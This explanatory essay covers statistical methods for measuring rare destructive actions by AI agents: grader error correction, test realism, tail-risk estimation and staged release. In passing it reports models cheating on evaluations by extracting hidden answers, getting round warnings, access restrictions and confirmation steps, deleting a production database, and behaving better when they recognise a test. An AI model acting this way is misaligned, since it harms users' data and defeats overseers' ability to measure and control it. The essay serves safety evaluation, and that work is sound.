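Suppose a grader flags 90% of destructive runs and mistakenly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless runs. If 1 in 10,000 runs is destructive, a million runs contain 100 destructive ones, and the grader flags 90 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless runs. Only about 8% of the flags are correct, and the measured rate is about 11 times the true rate.

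| False alarm rate | Share of flags that are real | Measured rate ÷ true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.9% | 101 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 10.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 47% | 1.9 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 1.0 |

In the last row the ten false alarms happen to cancel the ten missed cases. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives a general formula. If d is the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then for small p

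relative error of the measured rate ≈ f/p − (1 − d + f)

In the example, false alarms contribute +10 and missed cases only −0.1. Missing a tenth of the harmful runs is therefore a minor problem, but wrongly flagging a thousandth of the harmless runs makes the estimate almost useless.

Most of the failures an automated grader reports can be false. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes 21 automated evaluators that checked the output of an educational AI product. At first, only 24 of their 4,002 flags (0.6%) were real failures. After recalibration, 43 of 88 (49%) were, but the share still varied widely between evaluators. All 20 failures reported by the completeness check were false, while all 30 reported by the checks for truncated and badly formed output were real.

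OpenAI warns in its GPT-5.6 card that its automatic labels may have limited precision, especially for infrequent behaviours, and that its grader for fabricated facts is known to be less precise than others. It forecasts that 8.6 in 100,000 of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses would break the harassment policy. If the grader wrongly flagged just 1 response in 20,000, more than half of the forecast violations would be false alarms. OpenAI also reports that every case its monitor has flagged at severity 4, the highest level for misbehaviour in coding tasks, was either a false positive or a synthetic case written to test the monitor.

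### Correcting for known error rates

The measured rate q combines detected harm and false alarms, so q = d × p + f × (1 − p). Solving for p gives

p = (q − f)/(d − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models used as graders. In the example, (0.00109 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001) recovers the true rate of 1 in 10,000.

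The tester has to estimate d and f from runs that people have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in these estimates, and a way to divide the labelling work that narrows the interval. When harm is rare, the uncertainty in f can exceed the harm rate itself. Suppose the grader flags 10 of 10,000 runs that people know to be harmless. The estimated false alarm rate is 0.1%, with a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points, which is three times the 0.01% harm rate that the tester wants to measure. An estimate of 0.13% would make the corrected harm rate negative, and one of 0.07% would make it more than four times too high. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the harm rate would take ten million labelled runs.

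The same difficulty affects pass-or-fail tests. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the rate of flags, f + (d − f) × limit, where f is the share of safe runs the grader flags and d is the share of real failures it flags. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, an agent would pass by showing a flag rate below 0.109%, but even a perfectly safe agent would have a flag rate of 0.100%. Giving the safe agent an 80% chance of passing takes about 810,000 runs, even if the tester knows both of the grader's error rates exactly. With a perfect grader, 30,000 runs would be enough.

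A better remedy is for people to check every flagged run. In the example, they would review 1,090 runs out of a million and confirm 90 as destructive. Dividing 90 by the detection rate, d, gives 100 destructive runs, and the false alarm rate no longer matters. A rough estimate of d is enough. If the grader catches 45 of 50 known destructive runs, the standard error of d is about 4 percentage points, and an error of that size changes the estimated harm rate by only about 5%. However, the known cases would probably come from provoked tests, and the grader might be worse at spotting harm in ordinary work.

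Reviewers should also keep the false alarms. In content moderation, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* found that most false alarms were borderline material. For an agent, a false alarm might be a blocked deletion, and its cause may be worth fixing.

### When the grader treats two models differently

Grader errors cancel in a comparison of two models only if they are the same for both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines what happens when testers measure a grader's error rates on one model and apply them to another. Any mismatch is divided by the detection rate minus the false alarm rate (d − f), so a weak grader with a detection rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 10% would multiply it by five.

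When harm is rare, a small error in the assumed false alarm rate can mislead testers even if the grader is good. Suppose two agents both destroy data in 1 of 10,000 runs, but the grader's false alarm rate is 0.10% for the first and 0.12% for the second, perhaps because the second writes more about deleting things. If the tester corrects both results using 0.10%, the second agent will look more than three times as dangerous as the first.

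Detection rates can also differ between models. GPT-5.6 Sol described planned deletions more explicitly in its reasoning than GPT-5.5 did, which made destructive behaviour easier for a monitor to spot. OpenAI cautions that easier detection doesn't necessarily mean the behaviour was more common.

GPT-6 Astra received fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol in the replayed coding tasks (34 against 73), but its reasoning is less revealing, so the monitor may have missed more of its misbehaviour. If the monitor caught 90% of GPT-5.6 Sol's serious misbehaviour, it would have to have caught only about 42% of GPT-6 Astra's to explain the whole gap. So large a drop seems unlikely for data loss, because OpenAI found that a monitor could flag highly destructive actions without reading the reasoning. It seems more plausible for deception.

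### Bounds when nothing is flagged

If a grader flags nothing in n runs, false alarms can't have raised the result, but missed harm could have lowered it. Each run has a chance of at least d × p of being flagged, so the rule of three limits d × p instead of p, which gives

95% upper bound = 3/(n × d)

With 90% detection, 30,000 runs without a flag bound the harm rate at 1 in 9,000 instead of 1 in 10,000.

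The detection rate, d, also has a margin of error. If the grader catches all of 20 known destructive runs, d could still be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. Using 86% in the formula gives a bound of 3.5/n, with at least 90% confidence because each of the two estimates has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. Without known destructive runs, a tester who sees no flagged runs can't tell whether the agent is safe or the grader never flags anything.

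### Faulty answer keys and scoring rules

A grader program can follow its instructions perfectly and still give wrong results if the answer key is wrong. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists the kinds of fault for which 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks were removed. Some keys had the wrong passenger details, and some tasks referred to past dates, which made the requested action impossible. Other keys required actions that the airline's policy forbids, such as cancelling a flight that wasn't eligible for cancellation.

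With faults of the last kind, an agent fails if it follows the policy and passes if it breaks it. An agent that handled every task properly could have scored as low as 52% on the original set. Repeated runs can help find such faults. If several strong agents fail the same task every time, somebody should check the key. Repeated runs help less when the key is too lenient, since every agent then passes.

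A measured rate can depend on a judgement about how to count certain runs. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes in half its attempts. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting those runs as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. A report on destructive actions should likewise give the harm rate under each reasonable rule for what counts as harm.

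Ordinary mistakes can also make measurements wrong. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's health scores 19 days after publishing them because somebody had misconfigured the test. Williams and colleagues found that they had registered one of GPT-5.2's rates as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7, which made their forecasting method look better.

### Tests that differ from real use

A test can also be accurate about the wrong situations. Suppose a share s of real runs involve tasks, permissions or data unlike anything in the test. Then

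overall harm rate = (1 − s) × rate in tested situations + s × rate in untested situations

A test puts no limit on the rate of destructive actions in kinds of runs it doesn't include. Let s be the share of real runs that are of an untested kind. If s is 1%, 30,000 clean test runs show only that the overall rate is below about 1.01%. If the agent destroyed data in 1% of the untested kinds of runs, that would add 1 in 10,000 to the overall rate, as much as the upper bound the test sets for the kinds it covers. A developer can estimate s by drawing tasks at random from real use and checking whether the test contains anything similar. If all of 1,000 tasks have a counterpart, s is at most about 0.3%.

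Seemingly trivial differences can affect an agent's performance. Rabanser and colleagues changed details such as the order of data fields, date formats and the names of tool parameters, and compared success rates before and after. Princeton lists results for 13 agents on the corrected airline tasks. Nine did at least as well after the changes, but one lost 28% of its successes. Rewording the instructions reduced the success of 12 of the 13, by up to 26%.

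Changes of this size could matter far more for harm than for success. If a renamed parameter confuses an agent in 1% of runs, and a tenth of those runs end in lost data, the success rate will barely change. But the harm rate will rise by 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the rate in the running example.

Test settings can also make a measured rate wrong. OpenAI suspects that GPT-5.6 Sol's serious misbehaviour in coding tasks came partly from its persistence at the highest reasoning efforts, which OpenAI staff often use. It saw stronger effects when the system prompt emphasised persistence. A test at lower effort with a neutral prompt could therefore give too low a rate. Testing without the usual safeguards could give too high a rate. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra looked for a way around a warning or access restriction in 19% of runs, but OpenAI notes that the situations were mostly low-stakes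 and that controls in real use would plausibly stop many of these attempts.

### Changes after the test

Even a representative test measures the rate only for the versions of the model and tools that were tested. Developers update models under the same name. OpenAI, for example, says its system cards compare new models with recent versions of older ones, whose scores may differ from those published at launch. The company hosting a database might also add a delete command without telling anyone who tests agents.

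The measurement tools also change. OpenAI altered its simulation so much between the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 cards that it couldn't fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against what happened. By the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI's coding monitor had gone from tracking 6 categories of misbehaviour to 11, which could produce more flags from identical behaviour. Running the old and new models through the same pipeline, as OpenAI did, avoids this problem for comparisons within a card, but not between cards.

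A careful developer records the exact versions of the model, scaffold, tools and grader, and repeats part of the test whenever one changes. If an update raises the rate of destructive runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, a repeat of 3,000 runs has a 95% chance of containing at least one, but a repeat of that size can't detect a doubling. Even if the rate hasn't changed, the repeat has a 26% chance of containing a destructive run, so a single one should prompt a longer test before anyone blames the update.

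### When a model recognises a test

Language models sometimes write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about grading, rewards or monitoring, because models often don't distinguish clearly between a test and training. Such reasoning doesn't always affect what the model does. When it does, the measured rate could be too low if the model takes more care in a test, or too high if it is careless because it assumes that nothing is real.

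Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are. They gave complete transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each transcript came from a test or from real use. They also searched the reasoning in the original runs for metagaming.

| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Metagaming in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
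| Replayed ChatGPT use | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking (scoring well by cheating) | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench software repairs | 100% | 29% |

The classifier relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Many of its mistakes on real conversations involved users who were informally testing the model or wanted help with school assignments.

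In OpenAI's alignment tests, GPT-5.6 Sol showed more metagaming than GPT-5.5, especially on impossible coding tasks, but its rate on replayed traffic was "vanishingly low". In the replayed coding tasks, 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's runs contained reasoning about being tested, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. In Apollo Research's tests for deception, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 41.1% at the second-highest reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about GPT-6 Astra's alignment.

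If a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises one in a share a of runs, the measured harm rate is 1 − a times the true rate. If a is 9.6%, GPT-6 Astra's 34 serious flags in the replay would have been about 38 had it never recognised the test. If a is 50%, the true rate is twice the measured one, and if a is 99%, it is 100 times as high. A test of n runs with no harmful actions then gives an upper bound of 3/(n × (1 − a)) on the true rate.

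To check whether recognising tests explained GPT-6 Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI left out every task on which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so the recognition that the models wrote down doesn't explain the improvement, though unwritten recognition might. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that because GPT-6 Astra solves hard problems with far fewer words of reasoning, it may recognise tests more often and mention it less. This is a conjecture, but it fits OpenAI's finding that the model has more control over what its reasoning contains. METR raises a related concern that if future models show far fewer faults, they might only have learned to avoid detection.

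An agent can cause harm by mistaking a real environment for a simulation. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, but the institute couldn't yet tell how much this influenced the model's attacks on outside targets. In earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope. An agent could make the same error by mistaking a production database for a test copy.

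Replaying real tasks is the best available remedy because it removes most of the clues that the agent is being tested. It works less well for provoked tests that measure rare hazards, because those tests rely on designed situations.

### Behaviour tied to an untested condition

All the remedies above assume that the harmful behaviour can appear somewhere in the test. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains why it might not. Testers usually look for inputs that make a model misbehave, but billions of random inputs might contain none, and an intelligent system might deliberately behave well whenever it suspected a test. In general, a system that chose to misbehave rarely enough would pass any finite test.

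In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that checks the year whenever it receives an input. Until 2032 it behaves as its developers want, and from then on it does something completely different. A tester could try to simulate 2032 by changing the dates on newspaper articles, but a capable model might notice that other details didn't fit. In a test where the model never concludes that it is 2032, its harm rate is zero. Repeating the test a million times would correctly bound the rate under those conditions at 3 in a million, but would provide no information about how the model would behave from 2032 on.

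The Center proposes estimating the risk from the model's internal calculations, which may show that a harmful response exists even if nobody can produce the input that triggers it. The tester no longer needs one convincing article from 2032. A broad distribution of articles is enough, with random names for the president and other unknown details, as long as some rare combination would convince the model. The calculation then goes through the network layer by layer:

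1. Describe the possible inputs by a probability distribution.
2. Calculate approximately how the values in the first layer would be distributed, for example by fitting a normal distribution with the right means and correlations.
3. Use that result to approximate the next layer, and continue to the end of the model.
4. Pass the final distribution through a detector, a second network that outputs 1 for catastrophic actions and 0 for others. The probability of a 1 is the estimated risk.

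In the Center's illustration, an action counts as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active together. If each is active 1% of the time and they are independent, the probability of a catastrophic action is 0.01^20, or 10^−40, which is too small to measure by sampling.

The Center argues that such estimates can be useful even if they are inaccurate. Its examples of catastrophe, such as building a doomsday device, are so complex that a benign system would almost never cause one by accident, so any noticeable probability would suggest deliberate behaviour. This reasoning is weaker for destructive actions by agents, because deleting PocketOS's database took only one command, and an agent could easily send such a command through carelessness.

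### Objections to estimating from internals

The independence assumption can be badly wrong. If the 20 features in the illustration always occurred together, the probability would be 1%, not 10^−40. The Alignment Research Center also describes a network that calculates the same complicated yes-or-no quantity twice and checks that the answers agree. They always do, but a method that discards information about how the first answer was calculated treats the two as separate coin tosses and estimates a 50% chance of agreement. Partly for this reason, the Center considers the layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed and presents it mainly as a simple illustration.

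The method also needs a detector that recognises catastrophic actions, which the Center doesn't yet know how to build. The Center suggests using a weaker, trusted model with extra time to examine each action. If a stronger model could find harmful actions that the detector had no chance of catching, the estimated risk would be too low. For data loss, a program can inspect the database after a run, but the calculation through the layers never carries out a run, so it would have to include some model of the database and the agent's other tools.

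At Hilton's talk, a listener asked why the probability of catastrophe on one set of inputs should represent the probability on the very different inputs that cause concern. Hilton replied that any method of training against invented situations has the same problem, but wasn't sure this was a good answer. The Center accepts that if a model predicts a particular future input that the testers can't anticipate or imitate, the distribution they sample from may leave it out. It hopes to include the model's information about future inputs in the estimate, but has no established way to do so.

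Accurately calculating such probabilities for every possible network is also at least as hard as a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. The Center responds that trained networks aren't arbitrary. Training found whatever structure produces the harmful behaviour, so an estimation method with similar resources might be able to follow that structure.

Experiments don't yet favour the proposal, since the methods that used internal values did worse than importance sampling in Wu and Hilton's tests. Hilton acknowledged, when asked, that the best of these methods used only the last layer and that the distinction between it and studying outputs was somewhat arbitrary. The group has since turned to theory, starting with simple untrained networks. Its working conjecture is that a method based on a network's structure should be able to estimate anything random sampling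 can, at least as well.

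## Safety targets that testing cannot reach, and staged release

Long before AI agents existed, engineers in aviation, nuclear power and industrial control dealt with failure rates too low to measure. They set numerical targets anyway, and then had to decide what to do when no practical test could confirm that a system met them.

### What the targets count

US and European aviation rules limit catastrophic failures to one per billion flight hours, meaning that such a failure shouldn't happen in the whole operating life of an aircraft type. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years. For software, Western regulators accept evidence that the developer followed good practice instead of asking for a measured failure rate,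 according to Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*.

For industrial control systems, the standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels. The highest, SIL 4, limits dangerous failures of a single safety function, not accidents at the plant. A function that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown, may fail in between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 demands, and one that works continuously may fail between one and ten times per billion hours. Rabanser and colleagues quote only a limit of 1 in 100,000. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but also recognises that very low failure rates are hard to demonstrate that way.

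If the agent in the running example takes half an hour per run, its harm rate of 1 in 10,000 runs is one destructive action per 5,000 hours, which is 200,000 times the aviation limit. Losing a database is much less serious than losing an aircraft, so agents don't need to meet the aviation limit. But the argument about what testing can show applies to any target that is low enough.

### Why testing alone falls short

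In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight-control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

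Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough, because the frequent bugs show up first and each remaining one is rarer. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend from one experimental program and found that its developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. The last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear.

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock did the equivalent calculation for self-driving cars. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that it does no worse, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same hundred cars. Injuries and crashes are more common,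 so a few million miles without any would be enough to show that the fleet does no worse on those.

A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* asked why the calculation assumes only 100 cars, noting that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But putting that many cars in daily traffic would already be a large deployment. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes the resulting circular problem, in which the uncertainty is too great to justify deployment but only deployment can remove it.

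### Even odds

Littlewood and Strigini also showed how little a clean record says about the future when the tester knows almost nothing beforehand. Under a uniform prior,

chance that n runs are all clean = ∫ (1 − p)^n dp from 0 to 1 = 1/(n + 1)

The chance that 2n runs are all clean is 1/(2n + 1) by the same formula. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of n more clean runs after n clean ones:

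(n + 1)/(2n + 1) ≈ 1/2

After 30,000 clean runs, the odds are about even that the next 30,000 will also be clean. A fleet that makes a million runs a day would then have about a 3% chance of getting through the next day without harm.

The Jeffreys prior raises the 50% chance to about 71%, but no mild prior closes a gap of several orders of magnitude between the test length and the target. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer sees 1,000 hours without failure and concludes that the system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have put the chance at 46% before the test.

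### Conservative Bayesian inference

Developers have some evidence about an agent's harm rate beforehand, from earlier models, provoked tests and the agent's permissions, but they can rarely justify a complete prior distribution. With conservative Bayesian inference, they need only state a belief they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the harm rate is at or below a goal of 1 in a million. Many priors fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the weakest conclusion.

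Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked out this least favourable prior. For a clean test it has only two possible rates. The 90% sits exactly at the goal, the worst rate that still meets it. The other 10% sits just above the bound the developer wants to prove, where the rate is too high to accept but as hard as possible for clean runs to rule out. With prior confidence θ in a goal ε,

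confidence that the rate is at most p after n clean runs = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

For a goal of 1 in a million and 95% confidence in a bound of 1 in 10,000, this gives:

| Prior confidence in the goal | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 50% | 29,700 |
| 10% | 51,900 |

The usual calculation, which uses no prior, requires 30,000 trials, about as many as a developer would need if they initially thought there was an even chance that the goal was met. For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues found that being 90% confident beforehand that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers cut the required test distance from 275 million miles to 69 million, while being only 10% confident raised it to 476 million.

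No number of clean runs supports a bound below the goal, because the developer made no claim about lower rates. The method also requires much more testing after a failure than a uniform prior does. Zhao and colleagues calculated that supporting a limit of about 4 deaths per billion miles after one death would take 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. After a death, the least favourable prior assumes that a car meeting the goal would be almost perfect, so even one death is strong evidence that the car doesn't meet it.

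This reasoning depends on whether the 90% is justified. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy its rocket, although both had gone through expensive checks. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) calculate the effect of such doubt in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*. If an assessor is 99% sure that a system fails once in a billion uses, but thinks it could fail once in 1,000 if the safety argument is wrong, the risk on the next use could be as high as 1 in 100,000. Nearly all of that risk comes from the 1% of doubt, so improving the claimed rate to 1 in a trillion would barely reduce it.

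### The arithmetic of staged release

When testing cannot show that a system meets its safety target, the usual approach is to release it to a few users, monitor it, and let more people use it as its clean record grows. Self-driving cars have spread this way. Waymo's robotaxis were open to the public in ten US cities by early 2026, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026).

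Suppose a developer starts with 30,000 clean test runs and can repair nine losses per stage. The upper bound after n clean runs is 3/n, so a stage of 3n runs should produce at most nine harmful runs on average if the true rate is no higher than the bound. Each clean stage then multiplies the total by four:

| Stage | Runs allowed | Total runs afterwards | Next 95% bound, if all are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
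| Test | 30,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 90,000 | 120,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| 2 | 360,000 | 480,000 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 3 | 1.44 million | 1.92 million | 1 in 640,000 |
| 4 | 5.76 million | 7.68 million | 1 in 2.56 million |

The developer also needs a rule for stopping. If the developer halts at the first harmful run, an agent with a harm rate of 1 in a million has only a 24% chance of completing stage 3. Halting at the third harmful run in a stage raises that chance to 82%. The agent in the running example, whose harm rate is 100 times higher, would almost certainly trigger this second rule in stage 1, after about 30,000 runs. When a stage ends with one or two harmful runs, the next bound is higher, so the next stage has to be smaller.

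The total stays at three losses only if somebody notices each one immediately. Suppose users take a day to report a loss. At 10,000 runs a day, the running example's agent would cause about one more loss before the developer stopped it, bringing the total to four. At a million runs a day, stage 1 would end in about two hours, and the developer would learn of all nine expected losses afterwards. A stage therefore needs a daily limit on runs as well as a total limit.

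Bishop and colleagues derive the same fourfold growth with a different argument. If a developer is 90% confident that the harm rate is exactly zero, then after any number of harm-free runs there is at least a 95% chance that three times as many further runs will also be harm-free, even under the least favourable prior. For an agent, a rate of exactly zero is believable only if its permissions leave it no way to destroy anything. Bishop and colleagues also show that growth in the number of users shortens the time those further runs cover. If the number rises steadily from zero, the further runs take only as long as the release has lasted so far, and a sudden jump in users shortens that time further.

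All of this depends on later users resembling earlier ones. If the first users are enthusiasts working on spare copies of their data, their clean record is weak evidence that the agent is safe to connect to a company's live database.

### Why an update partly resets the count

After a model update, the developer's existing record describes the old version. Zhao and colleagues model the two versions as having separate unknown rates, linked by the developer's confidence that the new version is no worse. With complete confidence, the old record counts in full. With 99% confidence, the new version needs about 19 million more miles after the old version has driven 69 million clean ones. With 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million more, which is more than the old version needed originally.

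For the agent with a goal of 1 in a million, after 7,500 clean runs by the old version, the same formula gives about 2,100 more clean runs if the developer is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, and 19,300 if the developer is 80% confident. The second figure is so high because the developer's 90% belief that the agent met the goal was about the old version, and it carries over to the new version only if that version is no worse. A developer with independent evidence about the new version could base a fresh prior on it and might need fewer runs.

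### Limiting the damage

A developer can also reduce the harm each failure does. For example, Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear regulators' guidance assumed safety-critical software would never do better than one failure in 10,000 demands, and relied on separate protective systems for the rest of the required safety.

For agents, narrower permissions eliminate some dangerous situations. Backups reduce the loss from each deletion, perhaps from months of records to an hour's work, but not the number of deletions. A delay before deletion becomes final, like the 48 hours in Railway's dashboard, gives somebody time to notice. Confirmation steps help if the user reads them and the agent can't get round them. Rabanser and colleagues mention a purchase by OpenAI's Operator agent that bypassed the user's confirmation.

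It is tempting to multiply the failure rates. If an agent attempts a harmful deletion in 1 of 1,000 runs, the confirmation step fails to stop 1% and the backup fails 1% of the time, the product is 1 in 10 million. That is correct only if the three fail independently. In general,

chance that all fail = chance of the deletion × chance that confirmation fails, given the deletion × chance that the backup fails, given both

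By Crane's account, the PocketOS backups were in the volume that the agent deleted. The last of these chances was therefore close to 1 for those backups, however reliable they were on ordinary days.

Safeguards can fail together even without such a direct link, because some situations are hard for all of them. Suppose two safeguards each miss 90% of dangerous actions in one situation out of 100, and 0.1% in the others. Each misses about 1% overall, but both miss about 1 in 120, because nearly all their misses happen in the same hard situation. If their failures were independent, both would miss only about 1 in 10,000. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson found this kind of dependence among 27 versions of one program. On a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

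Butler and Finelli also calculated how much this assumption can affect the failure rate. In their example, three versions of a program each fail once in a million executions, and the system takes a majority vote every second. If the versions fail independently, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, it could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Ordinary testing could not establish independence, because joint failures would be too rare to observe.

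An easier check for agents is to start from harmful deletions that an agent has already attempted and see whether the backup restores the data each time. About 300 successes in a row would put an upper bound of 1% on the backup's failure rate for deletions of that kind. Bishop and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate a safety monitor's effectiveness separately from the system it monitors, so the tester has to repeat the check when the agent changes.

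### Can fast testing rescue the targets?

One objection is that the classic results don't apply to software agents, because testing them doesn't require roads or runways. Butler and Finelli accepted this in principle. If a system receives one input a month and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, it would need only 16 days of testing to reach their target. They set such systems aside because flight controls receive inputs much more often.

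Suppose an agent run costs £1 and takes half an hour, and the developer can do 10,000 at once. A million runs then take 50 hours and cost £1 million. If the grader wrongly flags 1 harmless run in 1,000, people have to review about 1,000 flags, which at ten minutes each takes 167 hours. The larger expense may be the scenarios. The table assumes that each costs £100 to prepare, that the intraclass correlation is 0.1, and that no run is harmful:

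| Runs per scenario | Scenarios | Total cost, before review | Approximate 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | £101 million | 1 in 330,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | £11 million | 1 in 175,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | £2 million | 1 in 31,000 |

So the objection is right about targets such as the 1 in 100,000 that the firm with 40 developers needed, because a large developer could afford to test them. It fails for a target of 1 in a billion, which would take three billion clean runs. Those runs would cost £3 billion, excluding the cost of preparing scenarios, and would take 17 years at 10,000 runs at a time. The developer would also have to repeat at least some of them after every update.

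Speed doesn't make a test realistic either. According to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles of self-driving by 2020, exceeding Kalra and Paddock's 8.8 billion, but had driven only about 20 million miles on roads. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts that testing a complete system may be feasible where developers can automate the testing or have high confidence in the simulation. Looking back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made very large tests possible, but wrote that the limit was now whether one can trust the test environment and the program that judges the results. If there is a 1% chance that the simulated database refuses deletions that the real one would carry out, a million clean runs still leave most of that 1%.
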